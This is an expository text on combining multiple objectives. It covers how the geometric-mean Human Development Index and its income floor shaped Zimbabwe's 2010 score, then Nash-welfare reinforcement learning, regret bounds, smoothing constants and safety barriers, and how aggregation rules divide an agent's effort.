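The bottle experiments changed the size of an objective's unit. A designer also has to decide where each scale starts, and that choice can matter more than the unit when a rule multiplies the objectives together. The Human Development Index is an example with published figures. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used it since 1990 to compare countries by health, education and income instead of income alone. The index was the arithmetic mean of three sub-indices, one for each objective, until UNDP switched to the geometric mean in 2010. Zimbabwe came last of 169 countries that year, with a score of 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, scored 0.239.

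The index switched to a geometric mean because of a familiar complaint that a plain sum lets one dimension make up for another at a fixed rate. Klugman (2010), in *Human Development Report 2010*, explains that the geometric mean ends this "perfect substitutability" and captures how well rounded a country's performance is. The argument is that health, education and income are hard to compare, so a change in any of them should show in the score. UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* adds that the new formula lowers scores most in countries with uneven development but changes ranks only moderately.

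### From $176 a head to a score of 0.14

UNDP first converts each indicator into a number between 0 and 1, using a lower and an upper bound:

$$I=\frac{\text{actual value}-\text{lower bound}}{\text{upper bound}-\text{lower bound}}$$

For income, it takes logarithms of all three quantities before applying the formula, because an extra dollar is supposed to do less for people who already have many. For education, it takes the geometric mean of two schooling indices and divides it by the highest value any country reached, 0.951. These are the figures for Zimbabwe:

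| Indicator | Zimbabwe | Lower bound | Upper bound | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 47.0 years | 20 | 83.2 | 0.427 |
| Schooling of adults | 7.2 years | 0 | 13.2 | 0.545 |
| Expected schooling of children | 9.2 years | 0 | 20.6 | 0.447 |
| Education, combined | 0.494 | 0 | 0.951 | 0.519 |
| Income per head | $176 | $163 | $108,211 | 0.012 |

The incomes are in dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Zimbabwe's was $13 above the lower bound, so its index is tiny:

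$$I_{\text{income}}=\frac{\ln 176-\ln 163}{\ln 108{,}211-\ln 163}=\frac{0.0767}{6.498}=0.0118$$

The score is the cube root of the product of the health, education and income indices:

$$\text{HDI}=(0.427\times0.519\times0.0118)^{1/3}=0.138$$

The published score is 0.140. Rounding can explain the gap, since an income 50 cents higher or lower moves the result by almost 0.002.

The arithmetic mean of the same three indices is 0.319, more than twice as high. Ranking countries by this mean would also have moved Zimbabwe up the table, about level with Burundi and ahead of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (0.293), Niger (0.296), Mozambique (0.301), Guinea-Bissau (0.309) and Chad (0.314).

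Health and education together contribute a factor of 0.605 to Zimbabwe's score (the cube root of 0.427 × 0.519), and income contributes a factor of 0.228. If Zimbabwe had matched the world's best figures for both life expectancy and schooling, the first factor would have been 1 and the score 0.228, still the lowest of the 169 countries. At an income of exactly $163, the score would be zero regardless of health and education.

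Zimbabwe's health and schooling were not unusually bad for the region. Klugman also lists a version of the index without income, in which Zimbabwe scores 0.472 and sub-Saharan Africa as a whole 0.436. With income included, the region scores 0.389 and Zimbabwe little more than a third of that.

The index is so sensitive to very low incomes because UNDP in effect takes the logarithm twice, once in the income index and again through the geometric mean. Another $10 of income per person would have raised Zimbabwe's score from 0.138 to 0.165. In China, where income was about $7,300 per person, the same $10 would have added less than 0.0001.

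### The price of a year of life

Any index of this kind contains an exchange rate between its objectives. For life expectancy and income, it is the extra income that makes up for losing one year of life and leaves the score unchanged. Write $L$ for life expectancy and $y$ for income. Apart from a constant and the education term, the logarithm of the score is

$$\tfrac13\ln(L-20)+\tfrac13\ln\!\big(\ln y-\ln 163\big)$$

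A small increase in $L$ raises this by $1/[3(L-20)]$ per year, and a small increase in $y$ raises it by $1/[3\,y\ln(y/163)]$ per dollar. Dividing the first by the second gives the price of a year:

$$\text{price of a year}=\frac{y\,\ln(y/163)}{L-20}$$

For Zimbabwe this comes to 176 × 0.0767 / 27, or 50 cents. The result does not depend on the upper bounds or the level of education. Under the arithmetic mean the price would be $y\ln(108{,}211/163)/63.2$, or 10.3% of income in every country.

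| Country | Income per head | Price of a year, geometric mean | Share of income | Price of a year, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | $0.50 | 0.3% | $18.10 |
| Liberia | $320 | $5.52 | 1.7% | $32.90 |
| China | $7,258 | $515 | 7.1% | $746 |
| Equatorial Guinea | $22,218 | $3,523 | 15.9% | $2,284 |

The switch multiplies the price of a year of life by the income index divided by the life expectancy index. The price therefore falls in countries that do worse on income than on health and rises in those that do better, such as Equatorial Guinea, which was fairly rich but had a life expectancy of 51. The factor for Zimbabwe is 0.028.

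The prices hold only for small changes, but the trade-offs for larger changes look just as odd. If Zimbabwe's income had risen by $10 per person while life expectancy fell from 47 to 36 years, its HDI score would have risen slightly.

UNDP uses the index to rank countries, and no government chooses its policies by maximizing it. An agent that did maximize it would also need to know how much effort each improvement takes, which the index doesn't include. If a vaccination campaign could add five years of life for the effort that raises income by a dollar, an agent maximizing even this index would choose the campaign. The calculation establishes only how much a given change counts under the rule once it has happened.

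### Ravallion's objection

Soon after the report appeared, Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in the index. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) puts the amount at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The richest country has 460 times the income of the poorest, but its amount is more than 17,000 times as high. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the amount in all but eight of the 169 countries. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could therefore improve its score with a little economic growth.

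He concedes that rich people can and do pay more to live longer, and that he has not settled the hard question of how far an index should reflect this. He objects that UNDP never discussed the exchange rates. Its reports had argued for twenty years that countries should not be judged by their income, but the new formula made income overwhelmingly important in the poorest countries.

In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion calculates that Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years, 41 years of schooling, or an income of about $240 to catch up with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Only the last is possible, so the index implies that Zimbabwe should pursue growth and neglect clinics and schools for the time being.

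*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2012) gives the full argument. It also makes the opposite objection about schooling, that the index values an extra year at many times its economic return. Under the formula above, adding one year to both measures of schooling in China would be worth about $3,000 per head, or 42% of average income.

Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had all worked on the 2010 report, defended their index. The first dispute was about Africa. Two economists had drawn on Ravallion's work to argue that the new formula made the continent look worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010) replies in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* that a method should be judged by whether its principles are sound, and that a lower score for some region is no argument against it. He also considers the effect on Africa small, since its score was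 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and 64.1% under the old one. He adds that the critics had offered no alternative grounded in a view of what matters.

In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) reports that Rodríguez gives a more radical defence against the charge about the price of life, holding that such prices have no bearing on the index and that it is even "incorrect" to calculate them. The index measures what people are able to be and do, and on this view it was never meant to put a price on anyone's life. Ravallion finds this hard to reconcile with the case for the geometric mean. That case depends on a claim about exchange rates, namely that the old formula was deficient because it let one objective replace another at a constant rate.

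Ravallion has the stronger argument here. Even if you don't express the exchange rate between income and life expectancy in dollars, the score still rises when Zimbabwe's income per person grows by $10 and its life expectancy falls by eleven years. Anyone who treats a higher score as progress therefore accepts that trade.

Rodríguez's appeal to principle does have some force against the claim that putting a low monetary value on life in a poor country is a mistake at all. A rule that puts the worst-off objective first must give the others little weight. People in Zimbabwe were living on about 48 cents a day, and a designer who wants the worst-off objective to come first can hardly object that income did. The problem is that the rule gives a small improvement in the income index 36 times the weight of an equal improvement in the health index, and nobody at UNDP seems to have chosen that number.

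Ravallion proposed replacing the formula with one of the economist Chakravarty's family of indices. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that these indices have more sensible exchange rates, but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. The paper traces each fault to an axiom and shows how to build an index that avoids both faults. Still, a designer who checks only the rankings, or only the exchange rates, could approve a rule that fails the other test.

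### Moving the income floor

Most of the factor of 36 comes from the $163 lower bound. UNDP knew that the lower bounds would matter. It explained in its technical note that the upper bounds cannot affect how two countries compare under a geometric mean, because changing one multiplies every country's index by the same factor. A lower bound is subtracted before the division, so changing it changes the ratios between countries. UNDP therefore tried to choose "natural" zeros or subsistence levels, the least a society needs to survive over time. It set the lower bound for schooling at zero and, based on long-run historical evidence, the one for life expectancy at 20 years.

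The 2010 index set its minimum income at the lowest figure ever recorded for any country, Zimbabwe's in 2008. This was 45 cents a day, just over a third of the World Bank's poverty line at the time. Zimbabwe, which had the worst score in 2010, was therefore measured against its own income from two years earlier. A record low is also an odd estimate of what a society needs to survive, because it depends on which crises have happened and how well statisticians measured incomes during them.

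Here is Zimbabwe's score with other floors and everything else unchanged:

| Income floor | Income index | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Price of a year of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.164 | 0.331 | 0.370 | $8.20 |
| $100 | 0.081 | 0.262 | 0.342 | $3.69 |
| $163 | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.319 | $0.50 |
| $175 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.316 | $0.04 |

Under the geometric mean, lowering the income floor from $163 to $100 nearly doubles Zimbabwe's score and makes a year of life seven times as valuable. Raising the floor to $175 cuts the score by more than half. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, and lowering the floor to $100 only raises its price for a year of life from $18.10 to $19.46. Ravallion likewise found that the geometric mean, not UNDP's new bounds alone, caused the fall in the price of life. He also found that other bounds would have softened the effect, and he calls the income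 floor arguably too high.

Lowering the income floor changes the priorities as well as the score. With a floor of $100, the income index has about five times the weight of the health index in Zimbabwe, down from 36 times. With a floor of $50, it has 2.6 times the weight. These changes happen even though Zimbabweans earn the same and live just as long, and no one has made a new judgement about whether health matters more than money.

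However, a lower floor makes the rule less responsive to extreme poverty, which the geometric mean was supposed to capture. Zimbabwe is still last with a floor of $100, but with a floor of $50 it overtakes the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Niger, Mozambique and Chad, although average income in Chad was six times as high. If the floor is low enough, differences in income among the poorest countries have almost no effect on the index.

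UNDP has kept the geometric mean (*Human Development Report 2020 technical notes*, 2020), but it later lowered the income floor to $100 and fixed the upper bound at $75,000. Both bounds probably still apply in the latest report. Zimbabwe's score for 2012 was 0.397 in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2013* (2013), almost three times the figure published for 2010. Applying a $100 floor to the 2010 data would have produced about half of that increase. The rest must come from newer data, changes to the other bounds and any recovery, so the two published scores are very weak evidence of how much life in Zimbabwe had improved.

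## Learning agents that maximize the product of utilities

Zimbabwe's income was $13 above the floor of the index, but a learning agent often starts at the floor, because it has earned nothing on an objective until its first success there. This is a particular problem for agents that maximize Nash welfare, the product or geometric mean of the objectives' levels. Researchers study such agents in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward over time, and in bandit problems, a simpler case where it repeatedly chooses among the same few options without knowing their rewards in advance. The objectives in this research are usually the utilities of different people or groups.

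### What the product has in its favour

The main advantage of maximizing the product of utilities is that the ranking doesn't depend on the objectives' units. Fan and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that collects gold, gems and swords on a small grid. When every item was worth 10 points, an agent that maximized a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. When they raised the value of swords to 50, the weighted-sum agent pursued swords and ignored gems. An agent that maximized Nash welfare, the product of utilities, collected roughly the same mix in both cases.

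In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) derive the product of utilities from four requirements on how to rank policies (rules for choosing actions). The ranking must prefer a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody, treat all parties alike, be continuous, and depend only on the ratios between what two policies give each party. For example, if one policy gives the first party twice as much as another policy does and the second party half as much, the size of those amounts must not affect which policy ranks higher. They prove that, with at least four actions available in every state, only Nash welfare (the product of utilities) and rules that rank policies in the same order meet all four requirements. Maximin fails two of them because it ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off and depends on the amounts.

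The argument depends mostly on the requirement about ratios, and accepting that requirement comes close to assuming from the start that units don't matter. The requirement also doesn't cover a party that gets nothing under either policy, since zero divided by zero is undefined.

Mandal and Gan also compare the product with maximin. The policy with the highest product gives each of $n$ parties at least $1/n$ of what it would get under the maximin policy, and in some cases a party gets hardly more than that. So with ten objectives, an agent that maximizes the product can leave one of them with about a tenth of what maximin would have given it.

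### Averaging before or after the logarithm

Most policies produce different results from one run to the next, so a designer has to decide whether to average the results before or after combining the objectives. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, illustrate the difference with an agent that has two objectives and three actions, which return (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Tossing a coin between the first and the last gives average returns of (5, 5), whose product is 25. The middle action's product is only 16, so the logarithm of the average return favours the coin toss. But every single run of the coin toss ends with a 9 and a 1, whose product is 9. The average of the logarithms therefore favours the middle action. For returns $R_1$ and $R_2$, the two scores are

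$$\ln \mathbb{E}[R_1]+\ln \mathbb{E}[R_2]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,[\ln R_1+\ln R_2]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over runs. Fan and colleagues set out to maximize yet another quantity, the average over runs of the geometric mean. The table compares all three on a common scale, with both logarithmic scores converted back into geometric means.

| Policy | From the logarithm of the average returns | Average of the geometric means | From the average of the logarithms |
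|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 10) in 99 runs out of 100, (10, 0) in the other | 9.95 | 9.9 | 0 |

Fan and colleagues use the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) to explain why they average last. They don't want to call a policy fair if it leaves somebody with nothing in every run and is balanced only over many runs. In their experiments, however, they replace the geometric mean with a sum of logarithms and describe the two as equivalent. That is true for a single known result, but the last row shows that the two need not be equivalent when results vary.

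Whether an agent averages before or after taking logarithms changes its behaviour a good deal. Kim and colleagues trained agents in a simulated taxi that can serve two groups of passengers within 50 steps. The agent that maximized the average of the logarithms served both groups in every run, while the one that maximized the logarithm of the average served only one group per run and varied which one. In a maze with three goals, the agent trained on the logarithm of the average collected 213.8 points in total, against 86.0 for the agent trained on the average of the logarithms. Scored by the average of the logarithms, however, the first agent got −0.19 and the second got 6.79. According to earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite, averaging first suits a policy that will run many times, and averaging last suits one that will run once. A taxi company might reasonably accept an imbalance that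 evens out over a week, but a patient who receives one course of treatment doesn't benefit from a good average over many courses.

Averaging after computing each run's Nash welfare also makes the problem harder. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible Nash welfare within a run, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. By contrast, the Nash welfare of the average returns can be computed efficiently. The agent also needs to remember what it has already earned, because the right action depends on it. If the agent in Kim and colleagues' example starts with a bonus of 2 for the first objective, the three actions end in (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), and the third now has the highest product.

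### Ties and infinities at zero

Suppose three people have to share two indivisible items. Every allocation leaves at least one of them with nothing, so the product of their utilities is always zero. Giving the items to the two people who most want them scores no better than throwing both away. Mandal and Gan note the general case when comparing the product with maximin. If every policy leaves someone at zero, all policies tie under both objectives. Leximin would still distinguish them by the second-worst result.

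Such ties remove a learning agent's incentive to improve. Fan and colleagues' taxi task, on which Kim and colleagues based theirs, has a separate objective for each route. The product is zero until the agent expects at least one delivery on every route, so an agent that has mastered two of three routes scores the same as one that delivers nothing.

Averaging the logarithms creates a worse problem than the tie. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of a zero, however small, makes the average minus infinity. An agent would then prefer a policy that always earns 0.01 on every objective to one that earns 10 on every objective but gets a zero once in a million runs. It also couldn't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of a zero from a 99% chance, because both score minus infinity. In an uncertain environment, nearly every policy has some chance of a zero, so nearly all of them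 would get the same score.

The same thing can happen over time instead of across objectives. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that receives a single reward each round and is scored by the geometric mean of its rewards over all rounds, which is a way of being fair to people who arrive one after another. Earlier work averaged each round's payoff over many hypothetical runs and then took the geometric mean. The 2026 paper takes the geometric mean within each run, which can never give a higher score than the older definition. If one of the options pays nothing on average, a learner that tries it even once scores zero for the entire run, although it couldn't have known the option was worthless without trying it. Under the older definition, a learner that picks its options at random would avoid a zero score, because its expected payoff in every round is above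 zero.

### How fast an agent can learn the geometric mean

An agent can have trouble when utilities are near zero, even if they never reach it. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, calculate how much a learner must lose while learning to maximize the geometric mean. The learner has $K$ actions and $T$ rounds. In each round it assigns a probability to every action, draws one, and sees the utility, between 0 and 1, that this action brings to each of $N$ parties, but not what the other actions would have brought. The utilities vary randomly around fixed averages.

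The score of a round is the geometric mean of the parties' expected utilities under the chosen probabilities. Since the averaging comes first, a small chance of a zero does no harm. The learner's regret is the difference between its total score and the score it would have had with the best probabilities from the beginning:

$$\text{Regret}=T\cdot\max_{p}\,\text{NSW}(p)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{NSW}(p_t)\Big]$$

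Here $\text{NSW}(p)$ is the score for probabilities $p$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero and the learner eventually does almost as well as possible. Zhang and colleagues present an algorithm whose regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\big(K^{2/N}\,T^{(N-1)/N}+K\big)$$

and prove that every algorithm has, in some environment, a regret of at least

$$\Omega\Big(\tfrac{(\log K)^3}{N^3}\,K^{1/N}\,T^{(N-1)/N}\Big)$$

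provided that $N\ge\log K$ and $T$ is large enough. The symbols $\tilde{O}$ and $\Omega$ leave out constant factors, and $\tilde{O}$ also leaves out logarithms. Both bounds contain the same power of $T$, so no cleverer algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. For the plain product, earlier researchers had found algorithms whose regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$ for any number of parties.

The power of $T$ determines how long learning takes. This table leaves out all other factors:

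| Parties | Regret, geometric mean | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01 | Rounds for the plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $T^{1/2}$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | $T^{2/3}$ | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 5 | $T^{4/5}$ | 10 billion | 10,000 |
| 10 | $T^{9/10}$ | $10^{20}$ | 10,000 |

The missing factors could change the larger figures by several orders of magnitude, so only the trend is reliable. The two scores do not differ with two parties, and the geometric mean becomes slower to learn with each additional party.

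The reason is its steepness near zero. Take ten parties, nine of which have a utility of 1. If the tenth has 0.5 and the learner overestimates this by 0.001, the geometric mean comes out 0.0002 too high. If the tenth has 0 and the learner makes the same error, it expects a geometric mean of 0.5 instead of 0. The product is wrong by only 0.001 in both cases. Mathematicians express this by saying that the product is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope has an upper limit, and that the geometric mean isn't. (The minimum is Lipschitz too, although taking the lowest of several noisy estimates introduces a bias of its own.)

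The algorithm therefore needs especially good estimates of small utilities. It keeps an optimistic estimate of each utility, the observed average plus a margin for error, and picks the probabilities that look best under these estimates. A utility between 0 and 1 can't vary much if its average is close to 0, so Zhang and colleagues can use a narrower margin for small utilities. Their analysis gives a regret of $T^{0.9}$ for ten parties, compared with $T^{0.95}$ under the standard margin.

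The proof of the lower bound uses an environment in which everyone except the first party always gets 1. One action gives the first party an average of $K/T$, and the others give it nothing. With ten actions ($K$) and a million rounds ($T$), the good action gives the first party 1 about once in 100,000 tries. A learner that tries all ten actions equally often will see this happen about once in the whole run, which is too rare for it to find the good action and benefit much. With ten parties, the geometric mean is 0.316 for the good action and 0.251 for an even mixture, so a learner that keeps using the even mixture loses 0.065 per round, or 65,000 over the run.

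The same learner's loss is 9 when measured by the product. The first party loses the same amount, since it gets 1 unit of utility over the run instead of 10, while everyone else gets a million. The product and the geometric mean have the same best action and rank all the mixtures in the same order, but they differ in how large a loss they assign to missing the best action. Here, "harder to learn" means that a tiny difference in utility becomes a large loss under the geometric mean. A designer who believes that the first unit matters enormously, say because it is the difference between some medical care and none, should accept the bound as a fact about the task, but for anyone else it is a drawback of the formula.

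The low regret of the product is also partly a matter of units. If ten parties all have 0.5, the product is about 0.001, so even a policy that loses all of it has lost very little by this measure. In Mandal and Gan's results, the units make the regret large instead. They consider runs of $H$ steps in which each of $n$ parties can get up to one point per step, so the product can reach $H^n$. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ runs, their upper bound on regret is $\tilde{O}(nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT})$. Both this bound and their lower bound grow exponentially with $n$. For the minimum, their upper bound is $\tilde{O}(H^2S\sqrt{AT})$, which doesn't depend on $n$. But dividing the upper bound for the product by the largest possible product, $H^n$, removes the exponential growth and leaves $nHS\sqrt{AT}$.

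Giving the learner more information helps more than changing the score it maximizes. Zhang and colleagues also study a learner that sees, after every round, what each action would have brought to each party. Its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ for any number of parties, even if an opponent chooses the utilities. The algorithm subtracts a penalty of $-\sum_i\log p_i$, which keeps the probability of each action from getting too close to zero. If an opponent chooses the utilities and the learner sees only the results of its own actions, no algorithm can bring the average regret down to zero, and this is also true for the product. In their counterexample, one action gives a reward in 40% of rounds and the other in 50%. The best mixture depends on how often both would have given a reward in the same round, which the learner can't observe because it tries only one action at a time.

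### Adding a constant

The usual repair for zeros is to add a small constant $c$ before taking the logarithm. The score of an objective is then $\ln(x+c)$, which is $\ln c$ at zero instead of minus infinity, and its slope at zero is $1/c$. Fan and colleagues do this in their experiments, where they maximize

$$\sum_{i}\ln(R_i+\lambda)$$

for the returns $R_i$ and a positive constant $\lambda$. The agent adds what it has already earned in a run to what it expects to earn, and chooses the action with the highest score. It achieved a higher Nash welfare than any of the alternatives they tried, including the best weighted sum and a schedule that worked on one objective at a time.

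They call $\lambda$ a smoothing factor and don't report its value, but such a constant also determines how much priority an objective near zero gets. A constant of 0.01 gives an objective at zero a slope of 100, and a constant of 0.0001 gives it a slope of 10,000. The table shows two consequences for objectives on a scale from 0 to 1. The first is how much the agent would lower another objective, now at 0.5, to raise an objective from 0 to 0.01. The second is the highest chance of a zero at which the agent would still prefer a gamble that leaves the first objective at either 1 or 0 to a certain 0.5.

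| Constant *c* | Slope at zero | Loss accepted elsewhere | Chance of zero accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.015 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.055 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.255 | 15% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.495 | 7.5% |

With $c=0.0001$, the agent gives up practically all of the other objective to gain one hundredth of this one, yet it still accepts a 7.5% chance of complete failure in a gamble. The penalty for a zero grows with the logarithm of $1/c$, so dividing the constant by 100 only halves the accepted risk. Reducing that risk to 1% would require a constant of about $10^{-30}$, which makes the slope at zero about $10^{30}$. No single constant makes the agent both moderate about small gains near zero and strict about the risk of ending there.

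The constant also takes away the main attraction of Nash welfare. Multiplying an objective by 100 now has the same effect as dividing its constant by 100, since

$$\ln(100x+c)=\ln 100+\ln\!\big(x+\tfrac{c}{100}\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ is negligible when returns are far above zero, so the ranking still doesn't depend on units. This was probably the case in the test with the swords, because an agent that earns at least 10 points per item over thousands of steps soon has returns much larger than any small $\lambda$. Units matter again when returns are close to zero, where the constant is needed. A designer could choose each constant in proportion to the typical size of its objective, but would have to know that size in advance.

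Negative returns are another difficulty. Fan and colleagues consider only policies whose accumulated rewards are never negative, because the geometric mean is undefined otherwise. But in their taxi environment, the agent loses 10 points on every objective whenever it tries to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place. An agent early in training that makes this mistake before its first delivery has a negative total on every objective, and adding a small constant doesn't make those totals positive.

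Kim and colleagues avoid negative inputs by replacing the lower part of the curve. Their function equals $\ln x$ from 1 upwards and

$$-\tfrac12(x-2)^2+\tfrac12$$

below 1. The two parts meet at 1 with the same slope. At zero the function has a value of −1.5 and a slope of only 2, and it continues smoothly into negative numbers. An objective near depletion thus gets about the treatment it would get under squared deviation. The cost is that units matter everywhere below 1, and what counts as 1 depends on how the designer measures the objective.

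### Counting the objectives above zero

Economists who study how to divide goods among people can break the ties without a constant. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, by Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, shows that maximizing the product of utilities gives strikingly fair results even when the goods are indivisible. The rule first finds the largest group of people who can all have positive utility, then maximizes the product within that group. With three people and two items, it gives one item each to two people, choosing the pair and the allocation with the highest product. The rule never throws items away, and its choice doesn't depend on the units of utility, because changing units can't turn a positive number into zero.

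The first stage, however, gives absolute priority to raising objectives above zero, even slightly. Suppose an agent with four objectives can either bring all of them to 0.01 or bring three to 0.9 and leave one at 0. The rule chooses 0.01 for all four. The plain product agrees, but only because it rates the other option at zero. The sum of logarithms with a constant of 0.01 would choose the option with three objectives at 0.9.

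A learning agent also has to know which objectives can be above zero. Someone dividing a list of goods can work this out from the stated preferences, but a learner has only estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' hard environment, an action that produces a reward once in 100,000 tries would count as lifting the first party above zero. A learner that followed the rule literally would have to prioritize finding that action over everything else, and it could never be sure that an action with no reward so far would never produce one. The designer could require a minimum level instead of any positive amount, but would then have to choose that level.

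### A logarithm that starts at a safety threshold

The infinite slope can also be useful, if the designer decides where it occurs. Kim and colleagues used it to stop a simulated two-legged robot from falling over. The robot has to move forward while using little energy, and its efficiency score is

$$\frac{R^{\rho}}{C^{\,1-\rho}}$$

where $R$ is forward movement, $C$ is energy use and $\rho$ sets the balance between them. At $\rho=0.1$, saving energy counts for much more than moving, and the robot often collapsed. Kim and colleagues explain that a fall ends the run early and so keeps energy use down. They added a safety objective that scores the robot's posture at each step, with up to 2 points for standing upright, and gave it the utility

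$$\ln(R_s-R_{\text{th}})$$

where $R_s$ is the total posture score and $R_{\text{th}}$ is a threshold. Engineers call such a term a logarithmic barrier. It hardly affects a robot well above the threshold, but its slope grows without limit as the total approaches it. The formula is the same as in $\ln(x+c)$, only with a negative constant. A positive constant moves the infinite slope below the range where the agent operates, and the threshold moves it up to a level that the designer considers dangerous.

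The robot stopped collapsing, and its efficiency at $\rho=0.1$ rose to 0.330, compared with 0.107 for the version without the safety objective. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that the robot fell over to raise its efficiency score, because preventing falls should then have lowered the score. The collapses were more likely a failure of training, which the posture score helped to correct. At $\rho=0.5$, the two versions scored 4.456 and 4.432, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs.

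A barrier needs a well-chosen threshold, much as UNDP's index needed a well-chosen income floor. Kim and colleagues set theirs at 0.8 points per step, or 400 points over a full run of 500 steps, and describe this as 80% of the highest achievable safety score. But their formula for posture gives a maximum of 2 points per step, so the threshold is 40% of the maximum.

The order of the averaging and the logarithm also matters. In the text, Kim and colleagues apply the logarithm to each run, so one run at or below the threshold would be infinitely bad, but their printed objective applies it to the average over runs. A robot that scores 900 in nine runs and 0 in the tenth, because it falls immediately, averages 810. This is well above 400, so the printed barrier gives it the same value as a robot that scores 810 every time. Preventing individual accidents requires taking the logarithm within each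 run.

But a true logarithm within each run is undefined below the threshold, and a robot learning from recorded falls needs a score for them. Kim and colleagues therefore use their piecewise function for the safety objective as well. Its slope is 2 at the threshold and 12 at ten points below it, so the robot still has an incentive to get back above the threshold after a bad run. However, a large enough gain in efficiency can now outweigh a fall.

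## Agents and controllers given a set point they cannot reach

The two-legged robot could learn not to fall, and the bottle carriers could learn to carry one bottle at a time, but other deficits persist whatever the agent does. A care robot may have to keep a patient free of pain that no treatment removes, or a greenhouse controller may have a target temperature that its heaters can't reach. Such an objective becomes the "negative utility monster" that Pihlakas describes in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, because it is always the furthest from its set point.

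His answer is triage, in which someone has to decide which objectives the agent should let go, much as doctors decide which patients to treat after a disaster. He compares this to planning problems in which half an action achieves nothing, so that a hunter who chases two rabbits catches neither. He doesn't give a procedure for triage. How badly an agent needs one depends on its aggregation rule.

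### How the rules divide effort

Suppose two objectives both start at 0 and have a set point of 1. The agent has one unit of effort, just enough to bring the first objective to its set point. The second objective is a hundred times less responsive, so a full unit of effort raises it by only 0.01. If the agent spends a share $s$ of its effort on this stubborn objective, the levels are

$$x_1=1-s\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_2=0.01\,s$$

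An agent using maximin equalizes the two levels, because otherwise it could raise the lower one by shifting effort. Solving $1-s=0.01s$ gives $s=1/1.01$, or 99%. Both objectives end at about 0.01, although the agent could have satisfied one completely.

Under the sum of logarithms, the score is

$$\ln(1-s)+\ln(0.01\,s)=\ln(1-s)+\ln s+\ln 0.01$$

The effectiveness of 0.01 only adds a constant, so it does not affect the best division, which is half and half. The agent would still spend half its effort on the stubborn objective even if a unit of effort raised it by only a millionth.

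The sum of $-1/x$ falls in between. Setting its derivative to zero gives $s/(1-s)=\sqrt{100}=10$, so the stubborn objective gets ten elevenths of the effort, compared with none under a plain sum. The table also includes squared deviation and the exponential penalty $\exp(cd)$ at two values of $c$.

| Rule | Effort on the stubborn objective | Stubborn objective ends at | Responsive objective ends at |
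|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Squared deviation | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Exponential penalty, *c* = 5 | 8% | 0.0008 | 0.92 |
| Sum of logarithms | 50% | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Exponential penalty, *c* = 10 | 53% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| Sum of −1/*x* | 91% | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Maximin | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the power means, the agent puts $100^{-p/(1-p)}$ times as much effort into the less responsive objective as into the more responsive one. The less responsive objective therefore gets less effort when $p$ is positive and more when $p$ is negative. At $p=0$, the logarithmic case, both get equal effort.

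Squared deviation does well here because its slope never exceeds 2, which is too little to offset a hundredfold difference in effectiveness. Pihlakas suggests this formula, so his rule is among the least prone to the problem he describes. But this holds only if the agent compares what its effort would achieve on each objective. Pihlakas also describes an agent that switches to whichever need is most pressing. An agent that looks only at the size of each deficit would put all its effort into the objective that is hardest to improve, even with squared penalties.

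If both objectives also start at 0.05 instead of 0, the share is still 99% under maximin, but it falls to 50% under $-1/x$ and to zero under the logarithm. The logarithm's slope at 0.05 is 20, too small to outweigh the factor of a hundred. The logarithm therefore creates this problem mainly near depletion.

### Effectiveness of exactly zero

If effort doesn't affect the stubborn objective, all options tie under maximin, as they did when three people had to share two items, so the agent may waste its effort. An agent using leximin puts all its effort into the responsive objective.

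For any effectiveness $a$ above zero, leximin gives the stubborn objective a share of $1/(1+a)$. The share rises as effectiveness falls, from 99% at $a = 0.01$ to 99.9999% at $a = 0.000001$, so the agent gives up the most for the stubborn objective when it can barely improve it. At $a = 0$, the share drops to zero.

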